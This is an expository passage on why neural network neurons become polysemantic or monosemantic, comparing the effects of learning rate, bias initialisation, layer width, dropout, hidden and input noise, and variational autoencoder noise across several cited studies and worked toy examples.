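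Suppose each feature is present with probability p and, when present, has a strength drawn uniformly from a range centered on zero. Then k = 9/(5p), and sharing can be worthwhile only if features are present on fewer than 60% of inputs. At p = 0.1, k is 18. Suppose such a network has three neurons and six features, five of them equally important. The sixth gets its own dimension if it is at least 2.1 times as important as each of the others, and the network drops it if it is less than 0.18 times as important. If its importance is between these thresholds, it shares dimensions with other features.

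Capacity depends on the angles between encodings, so rotating the layer doesn't change it, and a feature with a capacity of 1 can still be spread over every neuron. But capacity does distinguish sharing caused by a shortage of neurons from accidental sharing. When neurons are scarce, the best solution uses all the capacity. In the 256-neuron example, 64 neurons carry two features each, so 128 features have a capacity of ½ and the other 128 have a capacity of 1. The total is 192 out of a possible 256, and 64 neurons are unused.

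The remedies also differ. Adding neurons until there is one per feature removes the need to share, but accidental collisions persist until m approaches n². A small change to the trained network might be enough to undo a collision that arose by chance. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes copying the shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that later layers see no change, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and training for a few more steps. The hope is that each copy will take over one feature. In the toy autoencoder, where features with opposite signs don't interfere, each feature would go to the copy on which its entry happened to be larger. Both features would end up on the same copy half the time, so the procedure would need repeating.

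Shi and colleagues point out that a list of the features a neuron responds to doesn't show which explanation applies. Nobody has established which explanation is more common in large networks. Words with several meanings also complicate measuring polysemanticity in language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies neurons that seem to respond to several concepts when their inputs in fact share one such word.

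Networks can also spread a feature over several neurons when no penalty favours single neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on logical formulas and found that several neurons computed the same feature in parallel. For instance, each neuron in a group computes a version of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to detect that two inputs are both 1. Groups for different features share some neurons, which makes those neurons polysemantic, but a small overlap adds little error. There are many possible groups, since sixteen neurons offer 1,820 ways to choose four, compared with sixteen ways to choose one.

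### Equal loss, different neurons

If a network can reach the same loss with monosemantic or polysemantic neurons, the training procedure determines which kind it develops. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) studied this with features that do occur together. There were 512 features, each present with probability 1/64 at a random strength between 0 and 1, so an average input contained eight. A fixed random projection compressed the 512 strengths into 64 numbers, which were the network's input. The hidden layer usually had 1,024 ReLU neurons with biases, and the output layer was linear.

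In the first of three tasks, the feature decoder had to recover the 512 feature strengths. The re-projector had to predict a different random projection of the same features. The absolute value calculator received the projected difference between two sets of features and had to return the absolute value of each feature's difference.

To measure monosemanticity, they presented each feature alone at full strength and divided a neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if this ratio exceeded 0.999.

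On the decoder task, networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that just missed the cutoff. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and Jermyn and colleagues couldn't work out what those neurons computed. They weakly believe that these solutions are separate minima, because if a path of constant loss connected them, the number of monosemantic neurons should have kept changing after the loss settled.

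The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Representing 512 features in 64 dimensions makes each feature slightly similar to many others, so a neuron that responds to one feature also receives weak input from others. A negative bias blocks this weak input by keeping the neuron inactive until its input passes a threshold. Negative biases can filter out noise on the inputs in the same way.

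This suggested starting training with every bias near −1. Inputs to the neurons are initially no larger than about √p, which is 1/8 here, so no neuron fires and the gradient is zero. Weight decay, applied only to the biases, then pulls them slowly towards zero until some neurons begin to fire and learning starts. Jermyn and colleagues switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the finished network would be a minimum of the original loss. This probably works because, while the biases are still strongly negative, only the features that best match a neuron can activate it, so only those features' connections grow.

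With this start, decoder networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with a comparable loss. The exact starting bias hardly mattered as long as it was below about −√p, where 30 to 50% of neurons were monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature. Above that threshold, the number fell rapidly. The best network trained with an ℓ1 penalty was about as monosemantic. The penalty changes the loss and hurts task performance if it is too strong, whereas the starting biases change only which minimum training reaches. The two methods can be combined.

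Some polysemantic neurons remained, about one for each input dimension: 33 neurons for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128. Together they act as a nearly linear map that raises each output slightly, in proportion to the feature's apparent strength. This helps because a weak signal could be either a real feature or interference, so the best guess is a little above zero. A linear map of a 64-dimensional input has at most 64 independent directions, which explains why more neurons would add nothing, but not why there are one or two extra.

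The method has limits:

- On the absolute value task, a negative start was not enough by itself. It also needed a high learning rate or slower bias decay, probably because the task takes longer to learn and the biases otherwise fade too soon. More monosemantic networks also had a lower loss on this task.
- Very rare features cause the same timing problem, because the network sees each one less often.
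- Frequent features make monosemantic solutions disappear. The decline began at about 16 features per input, and at about 128, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons were left.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) took bias control further in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, training sparse autoencoders with an algorithm that keeps adjusting each neuron's bias so that the neuron fires rarely but doesn't die. They proved that the algorithm recovers all the true features when the data are sparse nonnegative mixtures that meet certain conditions. A practical version, tested on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. It also found more consistent features across training runs than autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest activations. However, the method doesn't change the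 language model's own neurons.

### Adding neurons

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the width of the hidden layer. On the decoder task, the loss fell until there were about as many neurons as features. Widening the layer further barely improved the loss but kept increasing the number of monosemantic neurons. The negative starting bias did not change the loss at 16 to 128 neurons, raised it slightly at 256 to 512, and lowered it above 512. Jermyn and colleagues took this as weak evidence that polysemantic neurons compensate for having too few neurons.

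Some features gained a second neuron, which allowed a more flexible output. With one ReLU neuron, a feature's output can bend only once as the feature gets stronger. With two, the output can stay at zero for weak signals that are probably interference, rise steeply where the signal could be either interference or the feature, and then follow the feature's true strength closely.

Networks with modestly more neurons than features gave every feature its own neuron. The collision formula predicts that 512 features would need about 65,000 neurons to bring the expected number of shared neurons below one. This difference fits the prediction that collisions become rarer when features occur together, but it could also come from the networks' ReLUs on the hidden neurons, their biases or their lack of an ℓ1 penalty.

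Wider layers require more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by removing connections at random before training, but removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that fully connected layers performed better for the same compute.

An earlier experiment on image classifiers also found gains from width. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units changed scene-recognition accuracy by only about half a percentage point, but many more distinct concepts had a unit that detected them. The paper also describes trying 1,024 and 2,048 units and discusses two possible limits: how well AlexNet can separate concepts, and how many separate concepts help to classify scenes. A unit that detects a concept isn't necessarily monosemantic, because it may respond to other things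 as well.

Researchers still disagree about whether more monosemantic neurons help or hurt a network's performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with the model's capacity.

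## Noise inside the hidden layer

Random noise on the hidden activations can also move features onto single neurons without an explicit penalty, depending on the kind of noise. The most familiar kind, Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron, gives no neuron a special role.

### Equal noise on every neuron

Suppose training adds an independent random number ε_k, with mean zero and variance σ², to each hidden activation. An output that reads the layer through weights w then receives the noise z = Σ w_kε_k, which has variance

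σ²(w₁² + w₂² + …) = σ²|w|²

Rotation preserves the length |w|, so the weights (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) pass on equally strong noise. If the noise is Gaussian, its whole distribution is the same in every direction. Rotating the toy autoencoder's encodings therefore doesn't change its expected loss, whatever the loss function.

The noise does affect the size of the weights. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, calculated what independent hidden noise adds to the expected squared error when the output layer is linear. The exact amount is

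Σ_k (noise variance on neuron k) × |u_k|²

where u_k is the vector of weights leaving neuron k. With the same variance everywhere, this is weight decay, the standard penalty on squared weights.

The result changes if more active neurons are noisier. When the noise variance equals the activation h_k, which must then be nonnegative, the penalty becomes Σ h_k|u_k|². If the outgoing weight vectors u_k all have the same length, this is an ℓ1 penalty on the activations. Poole and colleagues point out that cortical neurons have roughly this kind of noise.

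### The shape of the noise

Noise of equal variance on every neuron can still single out the axes if it isn't Gaussian. The difference appears in the fourth moment, the average of z⁴:

E[z⁴] = 3σ⁴|w|⁴ + κσ⁴ Σ w_k⁴

Here κ is the excess kurtosis of the noise on one neuron. The first term depends only on the length of w, but the second also depends on its direction. If w has length 1, Σ w_k⁴ is 1 when one neuron has all the weight, ½ when two share it equally and ¼ when four do. Gaussian noise has κ = 0, so the second term is zero.

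Coin-flip noise, +1 or −1 with equal probability, has κ = −2. With the weights (1, 0), the noise at the output is always 1 or −1, so its fourth moment is 1. With (0.71, 0.71), the two coin flips cancel half the time and otherwise add up to 1.41 or −1.41, so the fourth moment is 2. Spreading the weight over more neurons brings the total closer to a Gaussian, whose fourth moment is 3. Light-tailed noise therefore has the mildest extremes when it comes from a single neuron, while heavy-tailed noise, with κ above zero, has the most severe.

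This matters only if the loss depends on more than the variance. Squared error with a linear output does not, but the toy autoencoder has a ReLU on its outputs. When feature i is present, the output for an absent feature j is ReLU(a + z), where a = W_i · W_j is the overlap between the two encodings. For symmetric noise, the expected squared errors at overlaps a and −a always add up to σ²|W_j|² + a². The shape of the noise can only shift error from one sign of the overlap to the other. With coin flips of ±0.2 and an encoding W_j of length 1, the expected errors are:

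| Overlap a | W_j on one neuron | W_j split evenly over two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.042 |
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| −0.1 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

A negative overlap acts as a threshold that the noise has to exceed to get through the ReLU. Noise from one neuron exceeds this threshold by at most 0.1, while noise from two can exceed it by 0.18. A negative bias on the output works the same way. A bias of −0.2 would block all noise from a single neuron, but noise from two would still get through a quarter of the time.

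Training tends to make the overlaps between encodings negative. Interference pushes two encodings apart if they form an acute angle, and the table shows that noise makes a slightly obtuse angle better than a right angle. The encodings can still stay close to the axes. With as many neurons as features, each encoding can have one entry near 1 and entries of about −1/n elsewhere, which gives every pair an overlap of about −1/n. Light-tailed noise then favours single-neuron features, which agrees with Lecomte and colleagues' result that noise with negative excess kurtosis drives the encodings towards sparsity.

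### Dropout

Dropout is a common training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. If each activation survives with probability q, and the survivors are divided by q to keep the average unchanged, a linear output has variance

((1 − q)/q) Σ (w_kh_k)²

where w_kh_k is the contribution of neuron k to the output. Suppose q is ½ and the output should be 1. If one neuron supplies all of it, the output is either 0 or 2, and the variance is 1. If four neurons supply a quarter each, the variance is only ¼.

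Dropout therefore singles out the neuron basis, since the sum of squared contributions changes under rotation. But it favours spreading a feature over many neurons. In the toy autoencoder, neuron k contributes W_ik² to the output for feature i, so the variance of this output is proportional to Σ W_ik⁴. The same sum appears in the fourth moment above, but its sign is negative there for light-tailed noise and positive here.

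However, spreading a feature across neurons also adds error to the outputs of other features that use those neurons. If two features have encodings (1, 0) and (0, 1), again with q = ½, dropout causes an expected squared error of 1 when feature 1 is present, all of it on feature 1's output. Rotating both encodings by 45 degrees halves this error. But the output for feature 2 now receives contributions of ½ and −½ from the two neurons, which no longer cancel if dropout removes one of them. This adds an error of ½, and the output ReLU removes half of that. The total is ¾, so the rotated encodings still give a lower error.

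Adding two more features with the opposite encodings makes the two neurons hold four features. Any negative signal that the ReLU removes from feature 2's output then appears as a positive signal on the output for the opposite feature. The total error is 1 both before and after rotation. Dropout thus favours spreading features across neurons when there are neurons to spare, but this advantage can disappear when a layer is in superposition.

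The calculation also ignores interactions between layers. In *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, Helmbold and Long (2018) found that dropout in deep ReLU networks behaves quite differently from weight decay. On some simple datasets, dropout produces negative weights even though the correct output is the sum of the inputs.

### What dropout does in experiments

Two forum posts tested dropout in the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, which has more features than neurons. *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model* reports training many networks with two hidden neurons and recording the direction of the longest encoding in each. All features were equally important and present on 20% of inputs. Without dropout, the directions were spread evenly around the circle. With dropout, they avoided the neuron axes at low rates and clustered on them at rates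 above about 50%. The effect was weak or absent when features were present more often, and the author could not explain why.

The networks in *superposition and dropout* aligned with the neuron axes at a lower dropout rate, 40%. With two neurons and five rare features, they stored at most two opposite pairs of features, which lay along the axes, and never formed the pentagon that appears without dropout. Larger networks, with five neurons and 20 features, also showed less superposition when features were rare.

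The post's explanation, which its author calls mostly speculative, is that a feature spread over several neurons is more likely to lose at least one of them. At a dropout rate of 40%, a feature on one neuron survives intact 60% of the time, and a feature on four neurons only 13%. But the feature on four neurons disappears completely less than 3% of the time, compared with 40% for the feature on one, and partial losses cause smaller squared errors. So this argument alone doesn't explain the alignment. The calculation for opposite pairs doesn't explain it either, because it gives equal losses on and off the axes. That calculation assumes one feature at a time and no biases, whereas these networks had biases and inputs with several features, so one of these differences may explain the alignment.

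The aligned networks also performed worse. At a dropout rate of 15%, both performance and the amount of superposition were between those at 0% and 40%, and longer training did not close the performance gap. Incomplete training does not fully explain the reduction in superposition, because a network without dropout, stopped when it performed equally poorly, still had much more superposition. When features differed in importance and were often present, however, dropout slightly increased superposition, because the networks weakly represented some less important features that they would otherwise have left out.

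Larger networks offer more evidence that dropout causes redundancy. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats each layer as a noisy channel that erases a fraction D of its neurons. After N such layers, a network without redundancy keeps only (1 − D)^N of its information capacity, while one with an error-correcting code can keep 1 − D. At a dropout rate of 20% and ten layers, these figures are 11% and 80%. In image autoencoders, higher dropout rates generally concentrated activation variance in fewer directions, a sign of a more redundant code. Marshall and Kirchner conclude that such noise discourages monosemantic neurons.

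Redundancy uses up neurons that could represent other features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured this on a task where the network must tell whether certain input bits contain an odd number of ones. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations, calculated each autoencoder unit's share of the total activity, and took the exponential of the entropy of these shares to get the number of effective features. Ten equally active units count as ten features, while a rarely active unit adds little. Dropout reduced the number by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks, and also lowered accuracy. They suggest that dropout makes each feature occupy more neurons, which leaves room for fewer features, but describe the result as preliminary.

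Neither measurement shows whether features lie on single neurons. Rotating a layer's activations does not change the variance along their principal directions, and ideally it does not change the number of effective features a sparse autoencoder finds. The toy experiments are better evidence on this question because the experimenters could inspect each encoding directly.

Sparse activity and redundancy are not reliable signs of each other. Poole and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits with two layers of 1,200 ReLU neurons. Dropout, Gaussian noise and noise that grew with the activation all increased both population and lifetime sparseness in both layers. Dropout gave the sparsest first layer and Gaussian noise the sparsest second layer. The Gaussian result does not contradict the moment argument, because the hidden ReLUs already single out the neurons. All three kinds of noise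 also spread the variance over more directions, whereas Marshall and Kirchner saw the opposite with dropout in their much deeper autoencoders.

### Noise that differs between neurons

Gaussian noise can single out the axes if its strength varies from neuron to neuron. This happens in a variational autoencoder, where the hidden neurons are usually called latent units. For each input, the encoder produces a mean and a variance σ_j² for every latent unit j. The decoder reconstructs the input from a random sample of the resulting Gaussian distributions. The loss adds a penalty for precision to the reconstruction error. For a unit in active use, this penalty includes a term of about −½ log σ_j², which grows as the noise variance shrinks.

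In the standard design, the noise on different units is independent. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show that this choice, which they assume was made mainly for convenience, aligns the latent units with certain directions in the data. They illustrate it with a linear decoder that turns two latent units, x and y, into three outputs:

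(4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

Noise with variances σ_x² and σ_y² in the latent units x and y causes an expected squared error of 50σ_x² + 3σ_y². The coefficients are the squared lengths of (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), the vectors that x and y multiply in the decoder. If both variances are fixed at 1, the error is 53. Rotating the latent units by 45 degrees, and undoing the rotation in the decoder, changes the coefficients to 30.5 and 22.5, but the error is still 53.

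Suppose instead that only the product of the variances is fixed at 1, which keeps the logarithmic part of the penalty constant. With the original decoder, the error can then be reduced by putting less noise on x, which strongly affects the output, and more on y. The best variances are about 0.24 for x and 4.1 for y, which lower the error to 24.5. After the rotation, both units have similar effects on the output, so giving them different variances helps little, and the lowest possible error is 52.4.

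In general, the lowest error depends on the product of the lengths of the decoder's vectors. Rotation can't change the area that the two vectors span, so the product is smallest when they are at right angles. In the example, a small further rotation would bring them to right angles and lower the error to 23.2. For a linear decoder, minimizing this product leads to the principal components of the data. Rolínek and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear decoders, using a linear approximation around each input. They isolate the error due to noise, hold the total penalty for precision fixed, and assume that each latent unit is either precise or ignored by the decoder. In their experiments, the simplified penalty based on this assumption stayed within 3% of the true one for at least the last 90% of training.

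They also trained a version in which the noise on different units could be correlated. This restores rotational symmetry, so the alignment should disappear. The table compares disentanglement scores, which measure how well individual latent units match the known factors behind the data, from 0 to 1:

| Data | Independent noise | Correlated noise allowed | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of simple shapes | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
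| Points in a square, mapped linearly | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Points in a square, mapped nonlinearly | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Independent noise gave the best score on all three datasets, although scores varied considerably between runs. The comparison is good evidence for the mechanism because both versions had noise and differed only in whether it had to be independent across units. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) reports a similar comparison on the images of simple shapes. With independent noise, a stronger penalty on precision broadly improved disentanglement, and individual latent units came to correlate with separate factors. This trend did not appear when the noise could be correlated.

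A principal component may not be a feature. If two features usually occur together, the direction of greatest variance mixes them. If two independent features affect the output equally strongly, the noise does not favour separating them. For example, with two decoder vectors of length 5 at right angles, the lowest error is 50 both before and after a rotation by 45 degrees. Rolínek and colleagues note that variational autoencoders use differences in variance and do not directly favour independent factors, which is why later designs add explicit terms for independence.

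## Noise on the inputs

Noise added to a network's inputs also reaches its hidden neurons, but neurons with similar incoming weights receive similar noise, so redundancy doesn't protect against it. If a network duplicates a neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, independent noise on the copies partly averages out, but noise that both receive from the input doesn't. Poole and colleagues showed that small input noise is equivalent to noise on the hidden activations that is correlated in this way and disappears wherever the activation function is flat.

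Digit classifiers trained with noise on both their inputs and their hidden neurons developed sparser activity, but that result doesn't show which noise caused it. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) tested input noise alone in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* and found that it can make a ReLU network's activity sparse without any penalty on the activations.

### Three terms in the expected error

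The autoencoder has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Training adds fresh Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every coordinate of each input x, passes the noisy input through the network, and compares the output with the clean x.

Neuron j has incoming weights w_j, a bias b_j and outgoing weights u_j. On the clean input, its pre-activation (the number that enters the ReLU) is z_j = w_j · x + b_j. The noise adds a Gaussian term with standard deviation s_j = σ|w_j|. Let η_j be the resulting change in the neuron's activation, and let r be x minus the output for the clean input. The expected squared error is then

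|r|² − 2 Σ_j (r · u_j) E[η_j] + Σ_j |u_j|² E[η_j²] + Σ_{j≠k} (u_j · u_k) E[η_jη_k]

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error, and noise adds the other three. Two of them depend on how far each neuron is from the ReLU's threshold at zero. In units of s, the exact values are:

| Pre-activation z | Average change E[η] | Average squared change E[η²] | Small-noise approximation of E[η²] |
|---|---|---|---|
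| −2 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.500 | jumps from 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.758 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.960 | 1 |

The squared change favours inactive neurons because a neuron far below the threshold blocks the noise, while one far above the threshold passes all of it on. For inactive neurons, the paper's formula averages the squared noise without first subtracting the distance to the threshold. Correcting this favours inactive neurons even more.

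The average change is never negative, because the ReLU cuts off downward fluctuations near the threshold but lets upward ones through. It is largest at the threshold and fades on both sides. Bricken and colleagues conclude that active neurons should be well above the threshold. This step is weaker than the first, since the factor r · u_j can have either sign, and an upward shift helps if the output was too low. They also acknowledge that the squared change counts against a wide margin, because it keeps growing above the threshold. A stronger reason for a wide margin is that a strongly active neuron can make the same contribution to the output with smaller outgoing weights, which pass on less noise. Simply scaling up the incoming weights doesn't achieve this, because it amplifies the noise as much as the signal.

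The last term concerns pairs of neurons. If both are well above the threshold, E[η_jη_k] is σ² w_j · w_k, and if either is well below it, the expectation is close to zero. Neurons that are active together and have similar effects on the output therefore add less to this term if their incoming weights are at right angles, because their noise is then uncorrelated. Neurons that are rarely active together add little to it even if their weights are similar.

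### Why the ReLU matters

If the hidden neurons were linear, the network would keep its rotational symmetry for every noisy input, so no distribution of input noise could favour individual neurons.

A linear network can reduce noise only by shrinking directions in which the data vary little. A threshold can do better if a feature is rarely present. Suppose a feature appears in 5% of inputs with strength 3, and the noise has variance 1. The best linear estimate of its strength has an expected squared error of 0.30. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −1.5 and an outgoing weight of 1.25 lowers the error to 0.16 and is active on only 11% of inputs.

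In the same example, a neuron whose weights point midway between two such features at right angles to each other receives a signal of only 2.1 from each, with noise as strong as before. It can't separate either feature from the noise as well as a neuron aligned with that feature can. The aligned neuron's advantage depends on heavy-tailed data. For Gaussian data the best estimate is linear, so a threshold would not improve it.

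Karklin and Simoncelli (2011), in *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, had already found that noise makes thresholds useful. They optimised the weights and activation function of each of 100 model neurons so that together the neurons transmitted as much information as possible about patches of outdoor photographs, with noise on both the pixels and the neurons' outputs. With strong noise, the best activation functions stayed flat up to a threshold and then rose, as a ReLU does. The weights formed centre-surround patterns, in which a central spot and the ring around it have opposite effects, as in cells of the retina. When the noise was close to zero, the activation functions became smooth and the neurons responded to oriented edges instead.

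Under strong noise, neurons with weights learned under low noise transmitted about 10 fewer bits per image than neurons with weights learned under strong noise, and needed about 50% more spikes to match them. But Karklin and Simoncelli also penalized firing, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

### Why the older approximation fails

An older analysis, which Christopher Bishop published in 1995, approximates the effect of small input noise by adding a single penalty to the loss:

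σ²|J|²

The Jacobian J is the table of slopes that describes how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and |J|² is the sum of its squared entries. Bricken and colleagues report that training with this penalty instead of real noise produced neither sparse activity nor receptive fields like those in the brain. (A receptive field is the pattern of inputs to which a neuron responds.)

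This is puzzling, because the paper's appendix shows that the penalty also favours inactive neurons. In a ReLU network, an inactive neuron contributes nothing to J, so switching a neuron off can lower the penalty. The appendix also corrects Poole and colleagues' version of the formula, which multiplied matrices of incompatible shapes and squared the noise variance.

The shape of the penalty may explain this. The ReLU's slope is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so the approximation jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else, as the last column of the table shows. If a neuron is active on an input, a small change in its bias leaves the penalty on that input unchanged, so the penalty's gradient does not push the neuron to turn off. Real noise sometimes pushes the neuron across the threshold, and averaging over these crossings turns the jump into a slope that gradient descent can follow.

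*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) identifies the same obstacle in transformers. It argues that training can get stuck in spurious minima of a penalty on the ReLU's slopes, because small changes to the weights leave those slopes constant.

### What noisy training produced

The main experiment used 10,000 hidden neurons and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A pretrained network summarised each image as 256 numbers, and these served as the inputs so that the neurons would imitate a layer inside a larger network. During 800 passes through the data, the share of active neurons fell further when the noise was stronger. Three random starts gave almost identical curves.

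Each neuron's bias started at zero and became negative. Stronger noise made the biases more negative, up to a limit. The strongest noise took longest to have this effect, because the incoming weights had to shrink before the biases could silence most neurons. Starting with smaller weights sped this up.

All 10,000 biases converged to nearly the same value, and the incoming weight vectors converged to similar lengths. The number of active neurons then varied little between inputs, much as if the network kept only a fixed number of the largest activations. Replacing the separate biases with a shared one gave nearly identical reconstruction and sparsity, so the neurons didn't need individual thresholds and could specialise through the directions of their weights alone.

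No neurons were dead at the end of this experiment, so dead neurons did not cause the low activity. But with longer training, the Adam optimiser killed many of them. In a smaller network with 1,000 neurons and σ = 3, almost none were dead after 800 passes, but about 92% eventually died, with no change in the loss. Bricken and colleagues suspect the cause is Adam's running averages, which keep changing an inactive neuron's weights based on old gradients. Fewer neurons died with larger batches (more examples per training step).

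When the inputs were raw pixels, many neurons developed recognisable receptive fields. Some responded to oriented edges, like the basis functions of Olshausen and Field, and others had a centre-surround pattern. These receptive fields were clearest at noise levels from 0.3 to 1.5. An ℓ1 penalty with fixed-length weights produced edge-detecting neurons but no centre-surround ones. Bricken and colleagues judged the resemblance to biological cells only by eye.

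The activation function also mattered. GELU and ELU, smooth relatives of ReLU that are nearly flat only for strongly negative inputs, generally produced sparse activity too. Sigmoid and tanh generally did not, although a sigmoid network became somewhat sparser on raw pixels. Both functions flatten at both ends, so a neuron can also block noise by being fully on.

### After the noise is gone

Sparse activity mostly survived the removal of the noise. After the first 800 passes, Bricken and colleagues gradually reduced the noise to zero over another 800. The reconstruction networks stayed about as sparse as before and performed no worse. In networks trained to classify the images, 66% of neurons were active after training without noise, 55% after training with σ = 0.1, and 45% after training with σ = 0.3. Both networks trained with noise reached 94.3% accuracy, slightly above the 93.4% of the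 network trained without it. At higher noise levels, some neurons died as the noise was reduced, but they did not account for all the sparsity.

The same approach worked in a small language model. It was a transformer with three blocks, each with a feed-forward layer that received noisy inputs for the first 200,000 training steps. The measurements come from the end of training, at 1.7 million steps:

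| Noise σ | Active neurons, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1% | 18.4% | 29.6% | 3.048 |
| 0.3 | 17.2% | 11.7% | 25.2% | 3.025 |
| 0.8 | 15.5% | 5.6% | 18.6% | 3.002 |
| 1.5 | 13.3% | 4.6% | 14.8% | 3.009 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 2.2% | 13.7% | 3.011 |
| 8 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 3.134 |

At σ = 3, the second layer was more than eight times sparser than without noise, and the validation loss was slightly lower. Only σ = 8 clearly hurt performance. Weak noise had little effect on the first layer. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* also finds that noise on the inputs to feed-forward layers has limits in shallow layers, where the noise on different tokens is correlated and so less varied.

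Results in other deep networks were worse:

- In a classifier with three hidden layers, noise on the inputs made the second and third layers sparser but not the first. With Adam, this sparsity came from dead neurons once the noise had gone. Plain gradient descent avoided most of the deaths.
- When the noise entered just before a deeper layer, the network learned very large weights in the layers before it. The activations became so large that the noise hardly affected them. This is the reverse of the loophole in sparse coding, where shrinking the activations avoids the penalty.
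- AlexNet, an image classifier with convolutional layers, lost much of its accuracy. It reached 82% on new images without noise, but only 54 to 65% after noisy training with Adam, even though the noise had stopped long before the end. Preventing dead neurons did not help.

### When noise leaves the network dense

On the 256-number summaries, plain gradient descent sometimes found a solution in which about half the neurons stayed active and the biases did not change. This happened when the learning rate was low or the batches were large. These networks reached the same training loss as the sparse ones.

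The implicit terms that noise adds to the gradient come from averaging over the noise, so they remain however large the batch is. Bricken and colleagues suggest that large batches remove these terms by averaging the noise out of the gradient, but a more likely explanation is that this task has both sparse and dense solutions with nearly equal loss. The details of training would then determine which one the network learns, as the learning rate did in the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues.

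On raw pixels, even gradient descent on all 50,000 images at once, with a low learning rate, found a sparse solution with a lower loss than the dense one. Noise can therefore make sparse activity the better solution, depending on the data.

### From sparse firing to one meaning

Bricken and colleagues suggest that noisy training might reduce polysemanticity, but they did not test whether each neuron represented one feature. They confirmed that stronger noise in training reduced the covariance between the neurons' responses to noise, as the third implicit term predicts. But three simple measures of specialisation in the weights, including the cosine similarity between weight vectors, did not show that the structured receptive fields learned with noise were more specialised than the random-looking weights learned without it.

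Even extreme sparsity doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons. In the four-feature example from *Towards Monosemanticity*, cross-entropy loss is lower for a neuron that fires on both A and B than for one that fires on A alone. Bricken (2025) notes in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a thesis that includes both studies, that this problem need not arise with squared error, the loss used in the denoising experiments. If the network must output 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the others, both neurons give the same expected error, 0.5.

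Input noise can break this tie. Suppose the four features are unit vectors at right angles and the noise has σ = 0.2. The threshold can be up to 0.58 away from every feature for a neuron that separates A from the other three, but only up to 0.50 for a neuron that separates A and B from C and D. The first neuron gives the wrong response on about 0.2% of inputs and the second on about 0.6%, which raises their expected errors to 0.503 and 0.506. The monosemantic neuron is now better, but by less than 1%. With cross-entropy and no noise, the polysemantic neuron's loss is about 16% lower, so noise this weak would probably not give the monosemantic neuron the lower loss in a language model.

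Too much sparsity can also mix features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this in sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. When the autoencoder could use too few units per input, its units mixed features whose occurrences were correlated, even if the features lay at right angles to each other. In noisy training, the noise level affects how many neurons are active, so strong noise might cause the same kind of mixing. Nobody has tested whether it does in the networks that Bricken and colleagues trained.

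Results from sparse autoencoders trained on real language models support the same conclusion. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compared the 80 units that responded most strongly to each of several concepts. The autoencoders had less overlap between concepts than the original model, but some units still responded to several concepts, even though fewer than 1% of units were active at a time. Whether a unit counts as carrying a single feature also depends on the test. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that a unit may reliably detect one concept without playing a single causal role in the model's computation.

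Training against worst-case changes to the input, which an adversary chooses to cause errors, doesn't have a consistent effect either. Elhage and colleagues had predicted that it would reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that it did when the task was demanding for the network's size, but that networks with spare capacity could represent more features instead. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much training noise contributes to polysemanticity in ordinary trained models.

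## Nonnegative activity and the cost of firing

A biological neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and each spike uses energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proved that in linear networks these two constraints can lead each neuron to carry a single feature, without noise or a sparsity penalty. In artificial networks, a ReLU keeps activity nonnegative, and a penalty on squared activations stands in for energy use. The squared penalty alone can't favour single neurons, because it doesn't change when the activity vector is rotated.

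The features in this theory, which the paper calls factors, have a value on every input, like the position, size or colour of an object. In the toy autoencoder, by contrast, each feature is absent from most inputs.

### Why mixing factors costs energy

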